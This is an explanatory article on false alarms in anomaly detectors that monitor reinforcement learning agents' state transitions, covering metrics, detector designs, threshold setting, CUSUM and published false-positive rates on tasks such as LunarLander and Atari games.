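# False positives in state-transition anomaly detection for reinforcement learning agents

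## What is a false positive when an agent's transitions are monitored?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to choose actions by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings respond and a numerical reward scores the result. Once trained, the agent may have to work in conditions that differ from those in training, such as a failed sensor, a weakened motor or slippery ground. A state-transition anomaly detector is a second program that runs alongside the agent, compares each step of the interaction with the steps recorded in training, and raises an alarm when a step looks unusual. An alarm when nothing has gone wrong is a false positive, or false alarm.

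Counting false positives requires a definition of an anomaly, and researchers do not agree on one. They disagree mostly about whether an agent reaching a rarely visited state is an anomaly when the environment's dynamics have not changed.

### A lander and its records

LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down gently, is a common test case in this field. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares detectors on a version in which the craft's state is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rate of rotation, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent can do nothing or fire one of three engines (left, main or right).

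The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Here they include gravity, thrust and wind. Because the rule may involve chance, such as gusts, it is usually written as a probability, P(s′ | s, a), of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The state, the action and the next state together make one transition. For example, the craft is falling upright, the main engine fires, and a moment later the craft is a little lower and falling a little more slowly. The policy is the rule the agent has learned for picking an action in each state.

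The policy also determines what the records contain. Each action an agent takes alters the next state, so the policy helps to generate its own future inputs, as Mittag and colleagues point out, whereas an image classifier's inputs come from outside. A competent lander comes down slowly and nearly upright, so its flight records contain very few fast, tilted descents, although the simulator would compute those with the same equations. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on thirty flights by one finished policy, each lasting at most 500 steps, for a total of at most 15,000 transitions. This data excludes any crashes that occurred during the policy's 210,000 steps of training.

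Which states are unfamiliar to an agent also depends on its policy. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) examines on-policy algorithms, which update the agent only on data from its most recent version. States that appeared early in training but that later versions avoid drop out of the data, and the network gradually loses what it learned about them. The paper concludes that only a narrow band of states, along the paths the current policy takes, counts as in-distribution, and that this band is specific to the policy. Algorithms that keep a large store of old experience retain more. Two landers trained in the same simulator can therefore differ in which states are unfamiliar to them, even though the physics is the same.

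### Scores, thresholds and rates

The detector computes an anomaly score for each transition, with higher scores for more unusual transitions. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which engineers commonly set near the top of the range of scores from known fault-free flights.

Suppose a lander flies twenty episodes of 500 steps each, or 10,000 transitions, and an engine is faulty during 100 of those transitions.

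| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine faulty | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Nothing wrong | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The true positive rate is the share of anomalous steps that raise an alarm, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of nominal (fault-free) steps that raise an alarm, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 95 of 293, or about 32%. About two in three alarms are false despite the low false positive rate, because nominal steps outnumber anomalous ones by 99 to 1.

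Precision changes with that ratio. If the engine were faulty half the time, the same detector at the same threshold would give 4,750 correct alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 98%. Published tests tend to resemble this case. In the benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, the fault begins at step 166 of 500 and lasts to the end, so about two thirds of the steps in an affected flight are anomalous. Precision measured in such a test is of little use for a machine that breaks down once a year. The false positive rate carries over better, provided the nominal steps in the test resemble those in service.

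Lowering the threshold lets a detector catch more faults but also causes more false alarms. One common way to compare detectors with different thresholds is by FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps. In the table, it is 2%. A detector whose scores carried no information would have an FPR95 of about 95%, because it would flag nominal steps as often as anomalous ones.

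The other is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It cannot be calculated from the table alone, because it depends on the scores. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the particular threshold it uses.

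AUROC also depends on which nominal steps the anomalous steps are compared with. Mittag and colleagues took fault-free flights, labelled everything after step 166 as anomalous, and scored them. One detector, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories drift apart, reached an AUROC of 0.812 although there was no fault, because its scores run higher late in a flight than early on. When they instead compared each step after a real fault with the same moment of a fault-free flight, that detector's average AUROC over nine kinds of fault fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance.

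Reporting conventions also differ. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, reasoning that unusually low scores can also indicate an anomaly. Their figures therefore cannot fall below 0.5, and a detector that ranks normal steps as more anomalous than anomalous ones can still score well.

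### Per step or per episode

A false positive rate can be measured per step or per episode, where an episode is one complete run, such as a single flight. The two rates can differ by orders of magnitude. At 2% per step, a fault-free flight of 500 steps produces ten false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, only about one such flight in 24,000 would have none. Under the same assumption, limiting false alarms to 1% of fault-free flights would require a per-step rate of about 1 in 50,000.

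Independence is a poor assumption for an agent, though, because consecutive states resemble each other, and a lander that strays into an unusual attitude stays there for a while. If false alarms always came in unbroken runs of fifty, a rate of 2% per step would mean twenty runs in a hundred flights, and at least eighty flights would have no false alarms. The rate per episode therefore depends on how the alarms cluster as well as on the rate per step.

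A single paper can count false positives both per episode and per transition. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold of their alarm rule so that 1% of anomaly-free episodes trigger it, but compute their AUROC figures from scores on single transitions. Which count matters depends on what follows an alarm. If an alarm shuts the machine down, only the first one in an episode matters. The total number of false alarms may be the better measure when an operator just glances at a log.

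### Is an alarm in an unfamiliar state false?

A false positive can occur when the lander falls unusually fast, even though gravity is the same as in training, the engines work and the sensors are accurate. The detector has hardly any record of such a descent, so the score passes the threshold and triggers an alarm.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) treats this alarm as correct. It divides out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, meaning those unlike the training data, into two kinds. In state-based OOD, the agent reaches a state it met too rarely in training, such as a high-velocity state of the lander. In environment-based OOD, the agent works under dynamics that differ from those of training. Anyone who counts only environment-based OOD would call the same alarm false.

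Their formal definition shows where the unfamiliar state gets in. Write Π for the policy, T_t for the transition probabilities the agent experienced in training and T_d for those in deployment. Their first condition for OOD is

P( T_t(s₂ | s₁, Π(s₁)) ≠ T_d(s₂ | s₁, Π(s₁)) ) > δ,

where δ is a chosen tolerance. T_t is empirical: it describes what happened in the training runs, which need not match the simulator's true rule. Where the lander never fell fast, training supplies no reliable frequencies, and the two sides can disagree although the physics is identical.

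The second condition replaces T_t with the next state it predicts on average, and is based on how likely the observed next state s₂ is to differ from that prediction. Continuous values practically never coincide exactly, so the condition makes sense only as shorthand for a large enough error. This change widens the definition, because a state in which the outcome is very random now also counts as OOD, however often the agent has been there. State-based OOD thus covers both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and would remain even with more data.

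This broad definition is useful because a policy with little experience of a state may do something useless or dangerous there, and an operator would like to know before it does. Bykovets and colleagues likewise want to find states in which the agent cannot pick a good action with confidence, so that a human or a simpler, hard-coded controller can take over. On this view, the alarm is a warning about the policy, so it hardly matters whether the environment's gravity has changed.

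Other definitions treat an anomaly as a disturbance of the environment. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, define the task as detecting when the dynamics of a process have changed since training, because learned controllers often overfit to their training environment and a change can affect them in unknown ways. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which alter what the agent observes but not the dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which alter the dynamics. They argue for considering both, since a hailstorm obscures a self-driving car's cameras and also makes the road slippery. By these definitions, a fast descent under ordinary gravity is not an anomaly.

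Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use the word "novelty" only for sudden changes that last, and exclude one-off sensor or transition errors. Under this definition, an alarm at a single corrupted reading is a false positive, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues count the reading itself as an anomaly. In a small grid world with a door, they also saw alarms on transitions that had always been possible but that the agent had never explored. They call such an alarm "technically correct", since the agent had failed to learn about that part of its environment, but note that it is not always desirable. They leave for another discussion whether to judge alarms by the true dynamics or by what the agent has learned of them.

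The label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) does not settle what counts as a false positive. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the term does not identify what changed, which may be the starting states, observations, dynamics, reward or several of these.

Both purposes are sound, but they call for different responses. A lander in an unfamiliar state may need help for a few seconds, until it returns to a slow descent. If gravity has changed, such brief help is not enough, and Zollicoffer and colleagues discuss either halting the agent for retraining or letting it adapt its policy as it runs. Problems arise when a single set of runs is used for both purposes. In the experiments of Prashant and colleagues, 1,000 of the 2,000 test episodes took place in unaltered environments. Those episodes supplied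 both the cases of state-based OOD, where an alarm is a success, and the false positives for the environment-based score.

From here on, an alarm is false if the dynamics and sensors are the same as in training and there is no fault or attack, even if the state is unfamiliar. Where a study labels such alarms differently, its label appears with the figure. This convention is useful mainly because an experimenter can check it. Whoever runs the simulator knows whether the gravity setting changed, but there is no agreed cut-off for when a state counts as "insufficiently encountered". Some results may look odd. A single corrupted sensor reading makes an alarm true, but if the lander starts from a position never used in training, every alarm that follows is false, because a new starting point changes neither the dynamics nor the sensors.

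Some cases are still hard to classify. Prashant and colleagues trained the lander with gravity at −10 and drew altered values from a range of −0.1 to −12, which includes −10, so an episode could count as altered when its gravity was barely different from normal. One fault that Mittag and colleagues inject distorts the craft's motion only when the main engine fires, yet every step after the onset is labelled anomalous, including steps that follow the ordinary dynamics exactly. A false alarm in this sense can still be useful, because a lander that is falling too fast under normal gravity may be about to crash.

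## How does a detector turn a transition into an alarm?

Suppose one lander falls at nearly twice its usual speed under ordinary gravity, and another falls at its usual speed while gravity has doubled. Only the doubled gravity justifies an alarm. Some anomaly scores are higher for the second lander's transition, as they should be, but others are higher for the first, so the choice of score considerably affects how many false alarms a detector raises.

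Detectors all turn scores into alarms in much the same way. An engineer fits a model to recorded nominal flights, and the detector then compares the score of each transition, z_t, with a threshold τ to decide whether to raise an alarm. Some detectors first add up or average the scores of several steps. In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, every detector supplies one function that fits it to nominal flights and another that returns a score for each step. The detector receives only the record of states, actions, rewards and next states. It has no access to the simulator, so it has to infer a change in gravity from the motion.

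Engineers usually set the threshold on nominal flights that they held back from fitting, because a network's errors tend to be smaller on the steps it was fitted to than on new ones. A threshold set on the fitted steps would therefore be too low and cause false alarms. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, recorded 50 episodes of a finished policy, fitted their model on 90% of them and kept the other five for the threshold. Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 nominal trajectories for each environment.

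### Distance and density

The simplest scores measure how far a data point lies from the nominal ones. The Mahalanobis distance does this in units of the data's own spread:

z_t = (x_t − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x_t − μ).

Here x_t is the list of numbers that describes the step, μ is its average over nominal steps, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The small term λI keeps the matrix invertible when the data are too few or too regular. The score is high when the step is far from the average in a direction where nominal steps vary little.

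The score depends heavily on what x_t contains. Mittag and colleagues allow the state alone, the state with the action, or the whole transition. Suppose, ignoring the engines, that the lander's speed of descent in nominal flights averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that ordinary gravity adds 0.02 to the speed at each step. If x_t is just the speed, a harmless descent at 0.9 scores ((0.9 − 0.5)/0.1)² = 16. When gravity doubles, a lander at 0.50 reaches 0.54 instead of 0.52, which scores only 0.16. Any threshold low enough to catch the change in gravity would also flag the harmless fast descent.

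Now let x_t hold the speeds before and after the step, and suppose that the gain of 0.02 varies with a standard deviation of 0.002. The covariance matrix now reflects that the two speeds nearly always differ by 0.02. The score splits into one part for an unusual speed and another for an unusual gain in speed. The fast descent, from 0.90 to 0.92, still scores 16, all from its speed. The step under doubled gravity scores ((0.04 − 0.02)/0.002)² = 100, all from its gain. The ranking is now right, but even a small λ can reverse it. Setting λ to 0.0001 leaves the fast descent at about 16 but cuts the step under doubled gravity to about 2, because λ is much larger than the gain's variance of 0.000004.

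Haider and colleagues compared a nearest-neighbour score computed on states alone with the same score computed on whole transitions. The score is the distance from a new point to the closest points in the nominal data. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, adding the action and next state raised the AUROC for severe disturbances from 0.49 to 0.65. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the AUROC hardly changed (0.92 and 0.93), and on Reacher, a robot arm, it fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. Using whole transitions can help a distance score detect changed dynamics, but it does not always do so.

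Kernel density estimation drops the assumption that nominal data form a single ellipse-shaped cloud. It places a small bump, the kernel K, on each of the n nominal points and adds the bumps up:

p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σ_i K((x − x_i)/h), and z_t = −log(p̂(x_t) + ε).

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps, and d is the number of dimensions. The score is high when few nominal points lie near x_t. The small constant ε prevents taking the logarithm of zero. It also caps the score, so a slightly strange point and a very strange one can receive the same score when neither has a nominal point nearby.

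Density estimates need more data as the number of dimensions grows. Dividing each of the lander's six continuous state variables into ten bins and keeping the two binary leg-contact flags gives a state space of four million cells. The 15,000 transitions that Mittag and colleagues had for fitting can occupy at most 0.4% of them. A wide bandwidth fills the gaps but blurs the boundary between nominal and anomalous states, while a narrow one gives many possible states a near-zero estimated density.

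Density also depends on how long an agent stays in a state, which has little to do with whether anything is wrong there. Haider and colleagues describe this effect on CartPole and on Pusher, a robot arm task. In both, the agent quickly moves from its starting position to a stable one and stays there for the rest of the episode. The starting phase is a small part of the data, so density-based detectors rated it more anomalous than the steps with a real disturbance. A detector using a single multivariate Gaussian had an AUROC of 0.39 on severe CartPole disturbances, which is below chance.

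### Prediction error

A dynamics model avoids some of this trouble because it predicts the next state from the current state and action. The detector then scores the transition by how far the actual next state is from the prediction. When the lander's speed is 0.9, a good model predicts 0.92 and the craft reaches 0.92, so the score is low even if that speed is rare. Under doubled gravity, the model predicts 0.52 but the craft reaches 0.54, and the error of 0.02 raises the score. This method requires the model to predict well even at speeds for which it had hardly any data.

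The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues consists of five neural networks. Each takes the state and action as input and returns a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. Training minimises, for each of these numbers,

½ log σ²(s, a) + (s′ − μ(s, a))² / (2σ²(s, a)),

where s′ is the true next value. The second term penalises errors, less so where the network has declared a large variance, and the first term penalises large variances. A network therefore does best by declaring a large variance only where outcomes really are hard to predict, which is how it represents aleatoric uncertainty. To represent epistemic uncertainty, each of the five networks starts from different initial weights and trains on its own random resample of the data.

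At each step the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and keeps the error of the best one:

z_t = min over m, k of (1/|s|) Σ_i (ŝ_i^(m,k) − s′_i)².

Here m indexes the networks, k the draws from each network, and i the components of the state, of which there are |s|. The score is high only when none of the 1,000 predictions comes close to what happened. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum worked better than the maximum, median or mean in every scenario they tested. They explain that one correct prediction should be enough to call a transition nominal. With enough draws, one would in principle land near any outcome, including an anomalous one. They did not see this happen with 200 draws per network, but the number of draws is still a hidden setting that affects the detector's sensitivity.

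Haider and colleagues also tried scoring each transition by the probability density of the observed next state under the predicted distribution. This did about as well as sampling on CartPole, which has five state dimensions (AUROC 0.95 against 0.96), but worse on HalfCheetah, which has 23 (0.84 against 0.93). They attribute the gap to the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, in which even typical outcomes have very low densities and a tiny prediction error can change the value drastically. That would make the density a poor guide to whether a nominal step is unusual.

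Danesh and Fern's detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), also scores prediction errors but gets its predictions differently. It has a separate network for each observed quantity, such as height or tilt. Each network learns the quantiles of the next value, for example the level that the next reading stays below one time in ten, and can therefore generate random samples of that value. It works from the past observations, which it keeps in an internal memory, and it does not receive the action. An ensemble of e = 5 such models produces M = 8 samples each, and the score is the average distance from all 40 samples to the actual observation f_t:

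A_t = (1/(M·e)) Σ_i |f_t − f̂_t^(i)|₁,

where |·|₁ adds up the absolute differences over all the observed quantities. The score is high when the samples lie far from the observation on average.

Whether a detector scores a step by the mean or the minimum distance between the model's samples and the outcome affects false alarms. If a single quantity's next value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the model has learned that distribution perfectly, the mean distance is about 1.13σ on average. In a gusty stretch where σ is ten times larger, nominal steps score ten times higher even though the model has made no mistake. The minimum distance among many samples stays near zero in both cases. In an initial look at other ways of combining the samples, Danesh and Fern found none clearly better than the mean. Haider and colleagues preferred the minimum, but they used a different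 model, so their preference may not carry over to RIQN.

RIQN can also predict more than one step ahead. It predicts the next observation, feeds that prediction back in as input, and repeats this until it reaches a horizon of Δ steps. A longer horizon lets small deviations build up, and Danesh and Fern found that it helped with a sensor that drifts slowly. For most sudden sensor faults, a horizon of one step worked best. A longer horizon also adds delay, because the detector has to wait Δ steps before it can check a prediction against the outcome.

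*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), a detector for robots, accounts for randomness by dividing each prediction error by the standard deviation that the model predicts, so an error of a given size counts for less where that deviation is large. The detector averages the scaled errors over a window of steps and computes the Mahalanobis distance of that average from the values on nominal reference runs. The division protects against false alarms only where the model predicts high uncertainty. If the model makes a large error in an unfamiliar state but predicts a small standard deviation, the division makes the score larger.

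*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag and Dazeley, 2026) compares how likely a transition is forwards in time with how likely it is backwards. The method then compares this score with its nominal profile at the same timestep, to correct for drift during a normal flight, and smooths the result over a short window. Mittag and Dazeley report a higher average AUROC than PEDM at roughly a hundredth of the computing time. Their ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, suggest that the gain comes from conditioning on the action, the timestep calibration and the smoothing.

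### Disagreement among models

An ensemble offers another score that needs no outcome at all. Each of M networks predicts the next state, and the detector measures how far apart the predictions are:

z_t = (1/M) Σ_m ‖ŝ^(m) − s̄‖², where s̄ is the average prediction.

The score is high when the networks' predictions disagree, which tends to happen where they had little data. It does not depend on the observed next state, so the detector can compute it before the agent acts and warn that the agent is entering unfamiliar territory. For the same reason, the score cannot detect a surprising outcome. If gravity doubles while the lander is in a familiar state, all the networks predict motion under ordinary gravity, so the score stays low even though the predictions are wrong.

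Haider and colleagues tested a measure similar to ensemble disagreement, the variance over all the sampled predictions, which also includes the randomness that each network predicts. Its AUROC was 0.49 on CartPole and 0.48 on Reacher, no better than chance, and 0.70 on HalfCheetah and 0.74 on Pusher. The smallest prediction error from the same networks had an AUROC of 0.96 on CartPole and 0.89 on Reacher. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes on anomalous states. Ensemble disagreement is better understood as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, as Mittag and colleagues also describe it.

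### A limit taken from the world model

All the scores so far need a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid choosing one by comparing two quantities that the agent's own world model supplies. A world model is a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond, and the agent in their main experiments, DreamerV2, uses its world model to practise before it acts. The detector needs no separate fitting. Its inputs are:

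- x, the current image;
- h, a summary of what the agent has seen and done so far;
- z, a compact code for the present situation, which in DreamerV2 consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each;
- h0, an empty history, as if the agent had no past.

The world model can produce a probability distribution over z from the history, the image, both, or neither. With both, it produces p(z|h,x). With only the history, it produces p(z|h), a forecast made before the image is available. With only the image, it produces p(z|h0,x), and with neither, it produces p(z|h0).

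The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL[P || Q] = Σ_z P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)).

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows when Q gives little probability to values that P considers likely. The detector raises an alarm when

KL[p(z|h,x) || p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h,x) || p(z|h0)] − KL[p(z|h,x) || p(z|h0,x)].

The left side measures how much the image changes the forecast of a model that already has the history. The right side measures how much closer the image brings a model without the history to the forecast made from both the history and the image. Normally the left side should be smaller, because the history already predicts most of what the image contains. When the left side is larger, the history has become misleading, as when a door that has always opened stays shut.

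In an invented example, a nominal step has 0.2 on the left and 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 on the right, so the detector raises no alarm. After a change, the left side rises to 2.8 and the right side falls to 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, so the detector raises an alarm. The right side can also be negative, which happens when the model's estimate from the image alone is further from its best-informed estimate than its estimate from no information is. The detector then always raises an alarm, because the left side is a divergence and can't be negative.

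The limit and the score come from the same networks, at the same step and in the same units, so nobody has to tune a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to tuning because choosing a threshold requires some idea of how large future anomalies will be, and they assume that nobody has one. They also tested a simpler score, the average pixel difference between the image the world model forecasts and the one it reconstructs after seeing the real image. They had to choose a threshold for that score in each environment, and the thresholds ranged from 0.5 in two Atari games to 7 for a walking robot.

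A rule without a threshold can still raise false alarms. Kullback–Leibler divergences do not obey the triangle inequality, under which a direct route is never longer than a detour, so the rule's inequality can fail for mathematical reasons when nothing has changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge this and call the bound a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee. Their theoretical argument for it assumes that training has brought the left side of the rule's inequality to zero and that the model matches the true probabilities exactly. An operator who gets too many false alarms also has no setting to adjust unless they add a margin to the rule, which then needs tuning.

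At the start of an episode, when the history is still empty, h equals h0, the last term on the right is zero, and the two sides are equal. The rule then has no safety margin. Zollicoffer and colleagues report higher scores in the first few steps, because the world model starts from an arbitrary internal state. The method also requires a world model with a code like z. For a diffusion-based world model, which generates images directly, they had to use the pixel comparison instead.

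### The shape of recent readings

A fault can make a sequence of states unusual even when each step looks plausible. Dust on a camera lens, for example, causes errors that persist from one reading to the next, though each may be small. Nasvytis and colleagues designed the DEXTER detector for such cases. At every step, it takes the last ten states and treats each state dimension as a short time series. The software library tsfresh then reduces each series to statistics such as its minimum, maximum, median, number of peaks, and autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each reading resembles earlier ones.

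DEXTER scores those statistics with isolation forests, one for each state dimension. An isolation forest consists of many random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks one statistic and a random split value between its lowest and highest values, and divides the nominal data there until the points are separate. A new point that lies apart from the rest needs few splits before it is alone, so a short average path through the trees means a high score. DEXTER then averages over the m dimensions:

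A_t = (1/m) Σ_d a_d,

where a_d is the score from the forest for dimension d. The result is high when the statistics of the last ten readings are easy to separate from those of nominal windows. DEXTER uses no actions and makes no predictions, so it registers a change in gravity only through the pattern it leaves in the readings.

Because the score is an average over the lander's eight state dimensions, a fault in one sensor affects only an eighth of it unless the fault also disturbs the flight. A single odd but harmless reading stays in the window for ten steps and can raise ten scores in a row.

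So many statistics may not be necessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses two: the mean over an episode, and a kernel similarity to a summary of the training data, which falls as the episode moves away from that summary. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of about five percentage points over strong baselines, with about 600 times less computation, and concludes that many kinds of anomaly show up in a few simple statistics.

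### Setting the threshold

For every score except the world-model bound, someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, the threshold is a high percentile of the nominal scores for most detectors, but for PEDM it is the highest score on held-out nominal transitions. With this threshold, PEDM took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise its first alarm after a fault, although it had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors. Its scores rose after a fault but stayed below the threshold for a long time.

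Haider and colleagues compared three thresholds for PEDM: the mean held-out score, the maximum, and one and a half times the maximum. They judged each by its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. The maximum did better than the mean on CartPole (0.92 against 0.62) but worse on HalfCheetah (0.60 against 0.83). They attribute this to the amount of data. Five held-out episodes come to 1,000 steps on CartPole and 5,000 on HalfCheetah, and a longer record tends to contain more extreme scores, which raise the maximum. A threshold set at the maximum can therefore change when the engineer collects more data.

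The good result for the mean on HalfCheetah is also partly due to the test. About half of its steps were anomalous, and false alarms lower F1 less in that case than when anomalies are rare. If nominal scores are spread evenly around their mean, a threshold at the mean would flag half of all nominal steps, which is too many for practical use. Conformal calibration, a statistical method, is intended to make the choice less arbitrary by setting a threshold with a known error rate.

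### Adding up evidence over time

A detector that judges each step separately can react to a single freak value and can miss a small error that never goes away. The cumulative sum rule (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − v − k).

Here e_t is the error or score at step t, v is its nominal average, and k is the slack, the amount by which e_t must exceed v before the running total g increases. This total starts at zero and never falls below it, and the detector raises an alarm when g passes a threshold.

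In this example, v = 1, k = 0.5 and the detector raises an alarm above 3. The lander passes through a harmless but unfamiliar attitude, where the error is 3 for three steps, and then returns to normal.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error e_t | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total g_t | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Alarm | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

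CUSUM raises no alarm for a burst of one or two steps, which would have set off a simple threshold of, say, 2.5. When a burst is long enough to cause an alarm, however, the alarm outlasts it. Steps 4 and 5 are nominal but still count as false positives. Each further step with an error of 3 would prolong the alarm by three steps after the lander had recovered, because it would add 1.5 to the total and a nominal step removes only 0.5. These extra alarm steps raise the false positive rate per step but not the rate per episode.

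CUSUM works best on small, lasting faults. A steady error of 2 never crosses a threshold of 2.5, but it adds 0.5 to CUSUM's total at every step and triggers an alarm on the seventh. Errors of 1.5 or less add nothing to the total, however long they last.

The settings depend on the scale of the scores, which differs between environments. Danesh and Fern combined RIQN with CUSUM, using a threshold of 0.01 and a slack, which they call drift, of 0.0018. When Zollicoffer and colleagues ran RIQN for comparison, they adjusted both settings for each environment. Their thresholds varied by a factor of a million, from 0.0000001 for the Atari game Freeway to 0.1 for simulated robots.

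Nasvytis and colleagues use held-out episodes to set the threshold for DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER with CUSUM. They estimate the average nominal score from half of the episodes. They then record the highest running total in each of the remaining episodes and set the threshold so that 1% of those episodes exceed it. DEXTER+C has no slack (k = 0), so if the nominal scores average exactly v, the total has no tendency to return to zero and on average climbs higher in longer episodes. The threshold is therefore valid only for episodes about as long as the ones used to set it.

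Another flaw in the published pseudocode is that the running total can fall below zero during calibration, but in operation the rule resets it to zero whenever it would go negative. Suppose the scores in an episode differ from the average by −2, −2 and +3. In calibration the total goes to −2, −4 and −1, and its recorded peak is zero. In operation it goes to 0, 0 and 3. The total in operation is never lower than in calibration and is often higher, so a detector that followed the pseudocode exactly would tend to exceed its 1% target even on flights exactly like the ones used to calibrate it.

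## How often do these detectors raise false alarms in tests?

Published false positive rates range from under 1% to 99%. Detectors differ in quality, but much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and how they set the threshold. Some report how often a detector raises an alarm on nominal steps at the threshold it would use in deployment. Others report FPR95, for which the experimenter picks the threshold after seeing the scores of the anomalous steps.

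### One nominal step in ten

In 2021, Danesh and Fern measured false alarms at a working threshold on seven simulated control tasks: the lander, CartPole, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up) and four walking or running robots. In each run, a trained policy controlled the machine under normal conditions until a random moment, when one of eight changes began and lasted to the end. Four changes corrupted the sensors: random noise, a reading stuck at zero, a wrong scale factor and slow drift. The other four altered the physics: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity and altered parts, such as a longer pole or a weaker engine. Danesh and Fern kept the changes mild enough that the machine did not fall or crash at once, because a crash is trivial to detect. They made 1,000 runs for every combination of task and change.

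They counted false alarms per nominal step, and delays in steps from the change to the alarm. These are the results for RIQN with the CUSUM rule, predicting one step ahead:

| Task | False alarms, runs with sensor changes | Delay | False alarms, runs with altered physics | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 9% | 3.4 | 9% | 4.2 |
| CartPole | 17% | 5.1 | 16% | 3.6 |
| LunarLander | 7% | 5.1 | 8% | 6.7 |
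| Ant | 11% | 4.6 | 7% | 2.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 12% | 7.3 | 10% | 2.7 |
| Hopper | 12% | 4.1 | 12% | 5.2 |
| Walker2D | 12% | 4.5 | 11% | 4.4 |

Danesh and Fern also tried simpler predictors with the same alarm rule. These mostly raised a few more false alarms, with rates up to 20% on CartPole. The kind of change made little difference to the false alarm rate, as expected, since the nominal steps all come before the change. The gap between 11% and 7% for Ant must have some other cause.

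The alarm rule may be part of the problem. On Acrobot with sensor changes, RIQN's AUROC was 1.00, so within each run some threshold would have separated nominal from anomalous steps almost perfectly. Yet 9% of the nominal steps raised an alarm. Danesh and Fern used the same CUSUM settings for all seven tasks, regardless of the scale of the scores. They say tuning might help somewhat, but they expect that practical detectors will require fundamentally different methods. They think the false-alarm rate has to fall by orders of magnitude.

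Frequent false alarms also make short detection delays less impressive, because a detector that alarms often will make some quick detections by luck. On CartPole, RIQN had a 17% false alarm rate and took 5.1 steps to react to sensor changes. A device that alarmed at random on 17% of steps would take just under six steps on average. The comparison is rough, because real alarms cluster and a random device with clustered alarms would take longer.

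Haider and colleagues later tried and failed to reproduce the published RIQN results. In their own tests with severe disturbances, RIQN's AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.67, compared with the 0.78 to 0.87 that Danesh and Fern reported in 2021 for altered physics. The disturbances differed, so the results don't contradict each other outright, but the 2021 figures are best read as a starting point for the field.

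### Runs in which nothing changed

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested for false positives by running agents in the same environment they had trained in, where every alarm is false. They compared their own threshold-free rule, the KL bound, with RIQN and the pixel comparison, which were both tuned for each environment. RIQN had a million nominal transitions to learn from.

Delays were measured over 300 episodes in each altered version of the environments. The table shows the average delay for each of three alterations to four Atari games, where "0" means at most 0.01 steps.

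| Game | False positives, RIQN | False positives, pixel comparison | False positives, KL bound | Delay in steps, RIQN | Delay in steps, KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 17% | 4% | at most 1% | 103 to 509 | 0 to 53 |
| Kangaroo | 39% | at most 1% | at most 1% | 93 to 166 | 0 to 10 |
| Freeway | 24% | at most 1% | at most 1% | 0.5 to 2.9 | 0 |
| SeaQuest | 43% | at most 1% | at most 1% | 16 to 157 | 0 to 46 |

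The KL bound raised far fewer false alarms than RIQN and was faster on all twelve alterations. The results were closer between the KL bound and the pixel comparison. In the Boxing variant where the KL bound needed 53 steps, the pixel comparison needed 23 but had a 4% false positive rate. When SeaQuest's gravity was altered, the pixel comparison was again about twice as fast, with no visible increase in false alarms.

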